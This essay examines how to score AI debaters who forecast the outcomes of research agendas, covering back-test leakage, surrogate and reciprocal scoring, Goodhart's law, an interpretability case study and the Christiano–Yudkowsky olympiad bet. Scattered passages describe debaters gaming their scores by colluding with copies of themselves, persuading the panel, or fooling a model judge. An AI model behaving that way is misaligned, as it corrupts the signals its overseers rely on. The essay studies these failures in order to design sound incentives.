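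Part of the gap that Li and colleagues found may not come from leakage. A model's training data is more informative about the months just before it ends than about later ones, so newer questions are harder even if nothing has leaked. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved after the models' training cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061. The usual check for leakage, which compares scores before and after the cutoff, would have wrongly flagged all four.

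Zhang and Stadie also model how a leak improves a score. If the outcome is 1 or 0 and w is the share of the leaked answer that the model uses, then:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

improvement in Brier score = honest Brier score × w × (2 − w)

Suppose a team reached a milestone, and a debater with no hints of the outcome would have given it a 60% chance, for a Brier score of 0.16. If hints in the training data raise the forecast to 80%, halfway to certainty, the score falls to 0.04, which removes three quarters of the penalty. If the forecast without hints had been 95%, there would have been almost no penalty to remove. Leaks therefore distort scores most on surprising results that many people wrote about. In research, these are often the breakthroughs a laboratory most wants its debaters to foresee.

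A back-test can still be useful if the laboratory has one clean comparison. It can check whether errors jump suddenly at the cutoff, since without leaked answers they should rise gradually. It can also compare the debater with an older model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the debater's average score is 0.14 on projects that ended before its cutoff and 0.22 on later ones, a rise of 0.08. The older model's score rises by 0.03, from 0.20 to 0.23. The extra 0.05 is the estimated effect of leakage, so the debater's corrected score on the earlier projects is 0.19.

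This correction assumes that, without leakage, both models' scores would have risen by the same amount. An older model that is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge makes the leakage look larger than it is. Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to leading models and found one sign of leakage at a cutoff. In five models that had looked suspicious under the usual check, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested.

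Even a model with no memory of the results can sometimes deduce them from the question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* imagines a time-traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller can already grade the answer, it must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. A laboratory that back-tests "Will anyone fully explain a large model by 2030?" in 2026 has the same problem. At least 10% of the questions in one published set were trivial to forecast for this reason. The remedy is to keep only questions that would have been resolved by now whatever the outcome.

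Search tools can also leak information about later events. When the same researchers searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. A search for old interpretability papers could similarly favor the ones that later proved important.

The safest material is probably a laboratory's own unpublished records, as long as the laboratory hasn't trained its models on them. These records also include failed projects, which seldom become papers. *SciPredict* (2026) instead built 405 prediction tasks from natural-science studies published after 31 March 2025, to keep the results out of the models' training data. A collection like this becomes less useful over time, because newer models may have been trained on the studies.

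### Surrogate scores

Surrogate scoring scores a forecast without the final answer by comparing it with an imperfect substitute and correcting for how often the substitute is wrong. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) developed the theory, and Replication Markets used it to award monthly prizes while the replications were still under way.

Let s be the substitute's answer to whether a claim is true, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The substitute says yes to a false claim with probability e₀ and no to a true claim with probability e₁. If S(p, s) is the Brier score of forecast p against answer s, the surrogate score is:

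SSR(p, s) = [(1 − e₁₋ₛ) × S(p, s) − eₛ × S(p, 1 − s)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

Suppose e₀ is 0.2, e₁ is 0.3 and a debater forecasts 70%. Its true Brier score would be 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. The two possible surrogate scores are:

- substitute says yes: (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.3 × 0.49) / 0.5 = −0.15
- substitute says no: (0.7 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09) / 0.5 = 0.65

| | Chance of a score of −0.15 | Chance of a score of 0.65 | Average |
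|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 70% | 30% | 0.09 |
| The claim is false | 20% | 80% | 0.49 |

Unlike an ordinary Brier score, a surrogate score can be negative, because it has to be too high in some cases and too low in others for the substitute answer's errors to cancel out. On average, the debater gets the same score it would have received from the real answer, so honesty is still its best strategy.

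This makes the scores noisier. With these error rates, it takes about 1,600 questions instead of 384 to tell the debater that says 60% from the one that says 50% when the true chance is 60%. Using more questions may be worthwhile if the substitute's answers are available within days.

The substitute could be a quick test that the laboratory has already compared with final results. For example, the laboratory might know from earlier projects how often success on a small model fails to carry over to a large one. Replication Markets had no such test, so it used all the participants' forecasts to estimate a substitute answer and that answer's error rates.

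When the substitute comes from other people's answers, Liu and Chen need several more assumptions. People's mistakes have to be independent of one another once the true answer is fixed, and each person has to have the same error rates and follow the same strategy on every question. There have to be many questions and participants. The organiser also needs one piece of information about how often the true answer is yes. Without it, the same pattern of answers could come from a group that is mostly right or one that is mostly wrong.

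In tests on seven sets of human judgements, surrogate scores ranked people in much the same order as real scores did. Surrogate scores also came close to participants' true Brier scores in a forecasting competition. Liu and colleagues could not yet check whether the monthly prizes in SCORE went to the best forecasters, but participation rose after they began awarding the prizes.

If the laboratory is wrong about the error rates, debaters can score better by being dishonest. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance, and the laboratory believes its substitute marks 20% of false claims as true. If the real figure is 40%, a debater maximizes its expected score by forecasting 70%. An over-optimistic group of peers would therefore teach the debaters to be over-optimistic too.

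### Predicting other forecasters

Surrogate scoring from other people's answers is a form of peer prediction, which compares each person's report with other people's. In a simple version, two people earn a reward if their answers match. Each has a reason to be honest if the other is honest, but they also earn it if both always say yes. Liu and Chen mention experiments in which participants settled on dishonest strategies like this more often than on honesty.

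In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) try to prevent this by recruiting people with strong forecasting records. They divide the participants into separate teams. Each person's bonus depends on the squared gap between their forecast and the other team's median forecast, so the organiser can pay it as soon as everyone has answered.

In one example of the incentives, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work, and they win only if all three answers match. Agreeing on zero would be the easiest way to win. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, they have to do the work too to match her answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday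 11/15* describes accuracy as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

Because the score doesn't depend on events, the method can also cover agendas that nobody funds. A laboratory could ask for the chance that the full explanation agenda would reach its milestone if the laboratory funded it immediately and nothing else changed. Karger and colleagues recommend this kind of wording because an ordinary conditional forecast can reflect the reasons for a decision as well as its effects.

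In their first study, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities due at the end of the month, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group knew that nobody would score them. On the main standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the unscored group. On another measure, which also covered how uncertain people were, the matching group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 compared with −0.61).

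Participants in that study had good reason to expect an accurate panel, since its members had done well in earlier forecasting tournaments. People with a proven record on research agendas are much harder to find.

The second study shows that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 different policies and with no change of policy. The teams' rankings of how many lives each policy would save in 2020 correlated at 0.83, although the teams had not communicated. But their combined median forecast for 2020 with no change of policy was 280,000 deaths, and nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people died in the first nine months.

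A forecaster who had correctly expected 379,000 deaths would have earned a smaller bonus than one who said 280,000. The policy rankings may still have been useful, because a forecaster can misjudge the size of an outbreak and be right about which measures reduce it. Some of the rankings fitted later research. But the forecasters rated a strict three-week stay-at-home order as the best single measure, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Of 19 participants who answered a survey afterwards, seven admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

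Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore propose using reciprocal scores alongside scores based on actual outcomes. Each long-term question would be paired with one that asks forecasters to predict the other team's answer, so that they get feedback in "days, not decades". Once the long-term questions resolve, the organiser can check whether the forecasters who predicted their peers well also predicted events well.

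### When the forecasters think alike

All methods based on agreement are fragile when the forecasters make the same mistakes. If two debaters are copies of one model, each can predict the other's answer by working out its own. Both could answer 50% to every question and agree perfectly without doing any research. People would have to arrange this in advance, and organisers can try to prevent that by keeping teams apart, but copies can do it without communicating. Training could also produce this strategy by accident, since it reinforces whatever earns the reward.

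Surrogate scoring fails in a similar way. In the example with error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, suppose a debater gives a claim a 60% chance of being true but can tell that the copy serving as the substitute will answer yes. The debater then does best by reporting 100%. The correction assumes that the substitute's errors are independent of the debater's, which isn't true of a copy that shares the debater's misconceptions.

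Using different models removes only some of this risk, because they may have learned the same views from the same papers. Human experts from a single school are no safer. Suppose most of the panel favours translation tools, and its median forecast for question 3, about describing 95% of a large model's neurons, is 25%. A full-explanation debater that honestly forecasts 60% receives a penalty of (0.60 − 0.25)², or about 0.12, while one that matches the panel's 25% receives none. The laboratory would be training its debaters to predict the field's dominant opinion, which is close to what Hanson complained about in 1995, when he criticised the habit of rewarding popularity over being right.

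A debater may also lose by using evidence that its peers don't have. Karger and colleagues address this with large teams. If each person has a 10% chance of finding an obscure result, a team of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of missing it, so a forecaster can safely take the result into account. A single opponent has a 90% chance of missing it. The laboratory could let the panel read the debate before it forecasts, so that any evidence the debaters bring up counts. But each debater could then improve its score by persuading the panel, which brings back the weakness of an ordinary debate.

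The laboratory could limit the damage by having debaters predict each school of thought's answers separately. Karger and colleagues describe a project on China policy that identified four schools and suggested that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each would say. A debater that does this well has at least understood its opponents. The laboratory could also wait for real answers to a random tenth of its questions and stop using the agreement scores if they don't match the scores based on those answers. Debaters would take that check seriously only if their scores on the real answers counted for much more than their scores for agreement.

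### What faster research changes

AI systems may also shorten the wait by doing the research faster. How much they can shorten it depends on what has to happen before a question resolves. The waiting times below are rough estimates.

| Milestone | What settles it | Wait after the work is done |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of a stated theorem | A computer program that checks each step | Minutes or hours |
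| A better score from a small training run | A benchmark | Hours or days |
| Descriptions that let people predict what activates a neuron | Tests with outside raters | Weeks |
| A monitor that catches an incident in a deployed model | A real incident that other monitors miss | Months or years |
| A training method that keeps much more capable models honest | Experience with models that don't exist yet | Years |

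The quick milestones already suit AI-run research. The 2,653 experiments that Wang, Liu and colleagues collected averaged about 65 hours of computing on one chip, or roughly a working day on eight. A laboratory with enough hardware could run hundreds of them in a week and score its debaters on each.

For slower milestones, once AI speeds up some steps, the steps it can't speed up soon take most of the time. Suppose a year-long project consists of eight months of experiments and four months of tests with people. If AI makes the experiments ten times faster, the project still takes almost five months. Question 2 in the interpretability example depends on an incident in a deployed model. The laboratory could stage one in a simulation, but it would have to show that the staged incident resembles a real one.

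Faster research also shortens the wait for yes answers more than for no answers. A question with a deadline can resolve yes as soon as a team reaches the milestone, but usually can't resolve no until the deadline passes. AI progress can come well before forecasters expect it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in 2022 gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025.

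If the laboratory scores only the questions that have resolved so far, it will favour optimists. Suppose ten milestones each have a 30% chance of success by December, and teams reach two of them by June. A debater that forecasts 90% for every milestone then has a Brier score of 0.01, and an honest one that forecasts 30% has 0.49. If three of the ten have succeeded by December, their scores across all ten are 0.57 and 0.21. The laboratory should therefore wait for the deadline before it rewards anyone.

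The time available for decisions may also shrink. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano estimated a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development. He gave no single current approach better than even odds of controlling such a system, and said the hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving one another. If research and decisions both become ten times faster, debaters would receive no more scores before each decision than they do now, and fewer for milestones that depend on people or deployed models.

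## Milestones as stand-ins for the value of research

Suppose every question resolves on time, and question 1 resolves yes because the auditing agent found the planted behaviour in nine of the ten models. The laboratory still doesn't know whether it spent the year well, because laboratories don't fund interpretability teams just to pass a test on ten specially built models. The milestone is a proxy, a measurable result that stands in for the value of the agenda, which the laboratory can't measure directly.

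### How much a reached milestone proves

Suppose one agenda in ten is valuable. The milestone is one that 80% of valuable agendas reach, along with 30% of the others. Out of 100 agendas, 8 of the 10 valuable ones reach it, and so do 27 of the other 90. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an agenda is valuable once it has reached the milestone is:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 23%

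Meeting the milestone more than doubles the chance that the agenda is valuable, but it probably still isn't. Missing it is stronger evidence here, since only 2 of the 65 agendas that miss the milestone are valuable, or about 3%.

With these figures, the laboratory starts with a 10% chance that an agenda is valuable. Even a perfect forecast from a debater could only raise that to 23% if the agenda will reach the milestone, or lower it to 3% if it won't. To learn more, the laboratory needs a milestone that better separates valuable agendas from less valuable ones. If only 5% of the less valuable agendas could reach it, success would raise the chance to 64%.

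### Goodhart's law

Now suppose next year's budgets depend on the milestone, so researchers aim at it. Valuable agendas still reach it 80% of the time, but 60% of the others now do too:

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.62 ≈ 13%

The laboratory now learns very little when an agenda reaches the milestone, although every result is real and nobody has cheated. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Aiming at the milestone would probably help the valuable agendas reach it too, but even if 95% of them did, the figure would rise only to 15%.

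This could happen with Question 1. People who plant behaviours in test models may rely on a few standard recipes, and a team could tune its agent to those recipes without making it better at finding problems that arise on their own. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of Google DeepMind's turn towards practical interpretability, broadly supports the turn but warns that Goodhart's law is a risk throughout. The more researchers optimise for a test task, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal it stands for.

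The budget creates the pressure, not the Brier score, but debaters can make it worse by proposing milestones their agenda would reach even if the research were worthless.

Asking for several milestones helps much less once researchers aim at all of them. The table assumes that, for agendas of equal value, reaching one milestone doesn't make reaching another more likely.

| Milestones reached | Chance of value if 30% of other agendas reach each one | Chance of value if 60% do |
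|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 13% |
| Two | 44% | 16% |
| Three | 68% | 21% |

A laboratory can make a milestone harder to game by hiding the details of the test. For question 1, an outside auditor could invent new ways of planting behaviours after the team hands over its agent.

### What each kind of milestone misses

Laboratories could use many kinds of result as milestones. The waiting times here are rough estimates.

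| Milestone | Usual wait | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An independent team replicates the result | Weeks to a year | Whether a true result is important |
| A method improves a benchmark score | Hours to weeks | Whether the gain carries over to real use |
| Other researchers cite the work | Years | Whether they cite it because it is useful, fashionable or wrong |
| Later papers resemble the proposal | A year or more | Good ideas that nobody else pursued |
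| Experts assess the work afterwards | Several years | Mistakes that the experts share |
| A company uses the method in a deployed system | Months to years | Whether the method works as well as its users believe |

Replication is the milestone most closely tied to truth, but a finding can replicate and still mislead. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* points out that an original study and its replication may use the same faulty measure, so that both find the same effect and researchers misinterpret it both times. If a second team repeated Cammarata's audits with the same generous threshold for "one main function", it might well get 90% again.

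Benchmark gains are the milestones that arrive soonest, and language models already predict them best. They are also the easiest to target, because a team can test hundreds of small changes against the same benchmark and keep whatever raises the score.

Use in a deployed system seems closest to real value. Anthropic's use of its translation tool in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is a better sign of value than citations, but a company can adopt a tool because it is convenient. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, objects that the model writing the translations can invent the thoughts that the monitor is supposed to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods, and a milestone about deployment should require a similar check.

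### Forecasting what assessors will think

Expert assessment has the advantage of hindsight. Every few years the United Kingdom grades its university departments on their recent research and uses the grades to distribute funding. In *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations* (2015), Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues tested whether researchers could predict the 2014 grades of 33 chemistry departments. Sixteen chemists, including PhD students, filled in a survey and then traded for two weeks with about £30 each, betting on each department's average grade on a scale from 0 to 4.

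| Prediction | Correlation with the 2014 grade |
|---|---|
| Market | 0.71 |
| Survey average | 0.80 |
| Survey, weighted by self-rated knowledge | 0.82 |
| The department's grade in 2008 | 0.84 |

The market had smaller errors than the survey, but partly because its starting prices happened to be close to the grades of the weaker departments. More than half of the departments attracted four traders or fewer, and two attracted none.

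The 2008 grade predicted the later grade about as well as any forecaster did. That makes sense for departments, which change slowly, but a new research agenda has no earlier grade. The result also doesn't show that the grades measured quality, since the assessors and the forecasters could have relied on the same reputations.

The departments appear to have learned to aim at the grade. They could choose which staff to enter, and leaving out weaker researchers raises a department's average without improving its research. Some entered only about half of their eligible staff. Departments that entered a smaller share tended to do better than the survey had predicted (a correlation of −0.68), although the comparison with market prices showed no clear pattern.

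Counting citations would be cheaper than the assessment, which cost between £60 million and £250 million. But Munafo and colleagues cite a study in which the h-index, a standard citation measure, only weakly predicted the assessment's grades in chemistry and three other subjects, so the h-index, the grades or both must be a poor guide to quality. Munafo and colleagues don't recommend replacing the assessment with a prediction market either, because traders need a real outcome to predict.

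### Rewarding resemblance to later papers

A laboratory could also ask whether a proposal anticipated what other researchers went on to do. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained models with this aim. The model receives a research question and up to five older papers, and writes a proposal. A search then finds the ten most similar papers published after a cutoff date, and a second model rates how closely the proposal matches each one. The proposal's score is its best match:

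score = highest rating among the ten most similar later papers

The team trained on examples built from 2024 papers at three large machine-learning conferences and tested on papers from 2025. Training raised the average score of its largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, from 63.0 to 69.7. In 60 comparisons between the model's proposals and ones based on published papers, expert reviewers preferred each 25 times, with 10 ties. They also tended to prefer the trained model's proposals to those it wrote without this training. But the reviewers were judging plans, and ratings of plans can fall once somebody carries them out. The team had a coding agent carry out two of the proposals, and one improved accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 4.17%.

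Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours mainstream, incremental work, and that a strong original idea can get a low score because nobody else pursued it. Scoring a proposal by its best match makes this worse, because a proposal on a crowded topic has many more chances of a close match.

The test is also easier than choosing an agenda, because each research question came from a paper that later appeared at a major conference. The untrained model scored 62.6 when given only the question and 51.3 when given only the older papers, so much of the score depended on being told which problem to work on, which is what the laboratory wants to learn from an agenda debate.

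A debater trained on this score would learn to recommend what the field was about to do anyway. That could help a laboratory avoid duplicating other people's work, but it is a poor way to find a neglected agenda.

### Thirteen ways to count a replication

Even whether a result replicated depends on the criterion used. SCORE's researchers applied 13 criteria to their replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. Some of the variation arose because not every criterion could be applied to every paper, but different criteria also led to different verdicts on the same result.

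In SCORE, the original studies had a median of 206 participants and a median correlation of 0.25, while the replications had medians of 545 and 0.10. The last column shows how five of the criteria would classify an original study and replication with these values, under standard approximations.

| The replication succeeds if | Success rate in SCORE | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies combined show a statistically significant effect | 75% | Success |
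| The new effect isn't significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69% | Success |
| The replication alone shows a significant effect in the same direction | 49% | Success |
| The new effect lies within the original study's margin of error | 39% | Failure |
| The original effect lies within the replication's margin of error | 29% | Failure |

The first criterion is lenient because it counts the original study's evidence again, and SCORE chose only studies with positive results. The last two are strict because they also count a replication as a failure if it finds a much larger effect than the original. They suit a reader who needs to know the size of an effect, but the third is enough for a reader who only needs to know that the effect exists.

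The choice of criterion can decide who looks like a good forecaster. Someone who gave every paper a 75% chance would have a Brier score of about 0.19 under the loosest criterion and 0.42 under the strictest. The laboratory should therefore choose a criterion that fits the decision it has to make.

Question 3, about describing 95% of a large model's neurons, also has a definition problem. In a March 2025 post from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues warned that averaging over randomly chosen parts of a model can mislead, because the hardest parts to interpret may be the most active. Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons. People can describe 950 of them, which are each active on 1% of words, but they can't describe the other 50, which are each active on half of all words. The model passes the 95% test, yet 72% of the activity comes from the 50 neurons that nobody can describe.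 The auditor could fix this by giving more weight to neurons that are active more often.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

The same post describes a case where a practical test did help change a research agenda. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would correspond to one concept people could understand. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale these tools to larger models and to study how they work.

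Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the dictionary with, so the team looked for a practical task that it could measure objectively, that people outside the field cared about, and on which sparse autoencoders might have an advantage. It chose detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safety training) that the detectors had not seen.

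The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training examples. One based on about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help the team notice flaws in its dataset, such as formatting differences between harmful and harmless requests.

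The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Smith and colleagues say that this test alone would not have been enough to justify this decision. Other groups had reported disappointing results on related tasks, and the few successes were mostly on narrow or artificial problems. Smith and colleagues stress that they don't consider the tools useless.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed with their reading of the test. Marks argued that even an autoencoder that perfectly broke a model's activity into human concepts might not produce a better detector for new jailbreaks. If a simple classifier does a job well, that suggests people need interpretability less for that job, whichever tool they were testing. Neel Nanda, replying for the team, said that the conclusion rested on several kinds of evidence and that a tool justified on practical grounds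 should work on practical tasks.

Their disagreement fits the Bayes calculation. Suppose both sides start with a 50% chance that the agenda is valuable, and both think a less valuable agenda would pass the test 30% of the time. Someone who expects a valuable agenda to pass 80% of the time should lower their estimate to 22% after a failure. Someone who expects it to pass only 40% of the time should lower it to 46%. These numbers are invented, but a laboratory could ask both debaters for their own before the test, when neither knows which answers would help their case.

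The team wrote that it was surprised by how badly the autoencoders did and how well the probes did. If two debaters had forecast the comparison in 2024, the laboratory would have learned whether either anticipated the result.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) argued that individual neurons can be described concisely after all, which would weaken one of the main reasons for learning a separate dictionary.

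### Agendas that are slow to show results

Sparse autoencoders could fail a practical test because they were developed enough to be tested, whereas a theoretical agenda may have nothing to test for years. If a laboratory compares agendas by milestones, one that reached six last year will look better than one that had none to reach, even if the second is worth more.

A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the people behind the most important breakthroughs could hardly have explained in advance how their work would be useful. The commenter's examples are Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. But these are two of the most successful theories in history, and people who spent decades on ideas that led nowhere couldn't explain in advance how their work would be useful either.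 The argument is a reason to fund some slow work, but it doesn't help a laboratory choose which slow work to fund.

Missing an early milestone should count for little against a slow agenda. Suppose 15% of valuable theoretical agendas produce a measurable result in their first year, compared with 10% of other theoretical agendas. If an agenda starts with a 10% chance of being valuable, a year without a result lowers that chance to 9.5%. A judge who applied the earlier figures of 80% and 30% would lower it to 3% and might cancel a good agenda.

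A high success rate can also be a sign of excessive caution. An agenda with an 80% chance of producing one unit of value is worth less on average than one with a 5% chance of producing 30 units. SCORE's researchers similarly say that nobody knows the ideal replication rate, since exploratory research should produce many false leads and an occasional large reward.

There are also practical reasons to prefer quick results. Lindsey explains that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to investigate things its models have already done, including attacks on real computer systems. A theory that matures in ten years won't help with those investigations. As a compromise, Google DeepMind's team suggests that researchers on curiosity-driven projects explore for a limited time and then check what they have learned on a practical task. That suits a project of a few months better than a decade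 of theory. A laboratory could fund longer work from a fixed share of its budget that it leaves out of the milestone comparison.

### When success means that nothing happens

Many alignment agendas aim to prevent rare disasters, so their success may look the same as a year in which nothing would have gone wrong anyway. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that a safety method works, and that a working method would reduce the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to zero. After a year without incidents, the chance that the method works rises only to 50.5%.

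Question 2, on whether a monitor catches a real incident, has the opposite problem. If the laboratory's other safety work goes well that year, there is no incident to catch and the question resolves "no", even if the translation tool is good.

Planted failures, like those in question 1, avoid the wait. But a behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that developed unnoticed, and a model that is hiding something may behave differently from one built for a detection test. The laboratory could test this by checking whether the tool also finds problems that were discovered in older models after their release.

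### Judges' opinions are proxies too

In an ordinary debate, the judge's opinion is also only a stand-in for the value of the agenda. Suppose a judge endorses 60% of valuable agendas and 40% of the others. An endorsement then raises the chance that an agenda is valuable from 10% to about 14%, a smaller increase than the milestone gives in the first example.

Goodhart's law applies to the judge at least as strongly. Kenton and colleagues found that their model without a critic learned to fool its judge. If debaters learned to win endorsements equally often for good and bad agendas, an endorsement would leave the chance that an agenda is good at 10%. A debater can practise on a model judge thousands of times a day, but has far fewer opportunities to learn to manipulate an outside auditor's test.

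The judge's endorsement and the milestone may also be wrong in different cases. If their errors are independent, an agenda that achieves both has about a 31% chance of being valuable, compared with 23% when we know only that it reached the milestone. A judge can notice that a team passed a test by tuning its agent to that test, and a failed test can count against an agenda that the judge endorsed because of a good speech.

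The laboratory would still need to know how often valuable and less valuable agendas reach each milestone. It could estimate this from agendas it funded five or ten years ago, but somebody would first have to decide which of them had been valuable. That decision would be another expert opinion, though based on several more years of evidence.

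## When rival camps committed to predictions

People who debate research agendas often speak for whole schools of thought, and a year of milestones can test only a small part of what a school believes. People with rival views of a field have committed to predictions in public, and many of those predictions have now resolved. The best-documented cases are a bet on a mathematics contest, a tournament about threats to humanity, and an experiment that supporters of opposing theories of consciousness designed together.

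### The olympiad bet

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Christiano expected progress to follow fairly smooth trends, so that AI would visibly transform the economy before it became too powerful to control. Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps with little warning.

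Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and the comments under it show how hard he and Yudkowsky found it to agree on bets, despite their very different views. Yudkowsky listed events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years or a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth. But Yudkowsky could win that bet only once the end of the world looked too close for the growth to happen first, when the winnings would be of little use to him. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

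Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one question that would resolve soon: whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest in which school students have two days to solve six problems. Yudkowsky put the chance at at least 16%, and Christiano put it at 8%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests.

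Christiano at first thought 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. He later attributed the low first guess to a tendency to overrate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, and to Yudkowsky having picked the claim he disagreed with most. In a debate over agendas, a debater could likewise search its opponent's forecasts for the weakest one and bet on that, which would make the opponent look worse than it is.

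### One bit of credit

Christiano proposed to measure the winner's credit in bits. The credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two men gave to whatever happened:

- an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky
- no AI wins gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit, for Christiano

An observer who trusted both men equally beforehand would give Yudkowsky 67% of the weight after a gold, or Christiano 52% without one. The second shift is smaller because both men thought a gold unlikely.

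Neither man could expect to learn much from a single bet like this. If 16% was exactly right, Yudkowsky's expected credit was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. He would have needed about 20 independent bets of the same kind to expect one bit in total. Christiano wrote that he would have preferred a bigger portfolio of bets.

The words "at least" were also a problem because they would have let Yudkowsky hint after a gold that he had really expected it, without losing points for that confidence if no gold came. Christiano asked him to state a higher number if he wanted more credit. A forecast of 30%, for example, would have gained 1.9 bits with a gold and lost 0.4 bits without one. Christiano emailed Yudkowsky about it and then treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

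One commenter thought even a one-bit update was far too much and suggested changing the odds between the two men to about 1.05 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, which would move Yudkowsky's weight from 50% to 51%. Christiano largely agreed. Each man had thought about the question for only a few hours, so the bet compared two quick guesses about competition mathematics more than two theories of AI. Christiano moved the 2 to 1 rule to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable "to just not update much one way or the other".

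He also noted that a surprise in automated theorem proving would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded, profitable fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate. He still committed to raising his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his chance of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, if an AI won gold. He would raise both by less if AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems, and he would not change either estimate after a silver or bronze.

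### An unsettled deadline

The two men had forecast slightly different events. Both had started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. Its rules required developers to release the system openly before the contest. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and gave his 16% for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before an olympiad winning gold at that olympiad. A system that a company finished in October 2025 and tested on July's problems might have satisfied Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.

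Christiano later said he would have given about 10% for a version that allowed attempts until the end of the year. At that probability, a gold would have earned Yudkowsky log₂(0.16 / 0.10), or 0.68 bits, about a third less than with the deadline they used.

A Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, added a third version of the question, which would resolve yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems if it had never seen them. In the market's comments, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected to work out with Christiano how their bet settled. Christiano told the traders that he would judge only on the 2025 contest.

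He published detailed terms before that contest. By 15 July 2025, the software and the computing cluster had to exist and the developers had to have chosen their settings. The system had four and a half hours for each day's problems and received no partial credit. A company could not run a hundred attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and use his own probability if the grading was seriously in doubt. These rules are good, but he published them more than three years after the forecasts.

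### What the gold medals showed

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Three former medallists had graded each proof. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model, certified by the olympiad's own graders. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limits.

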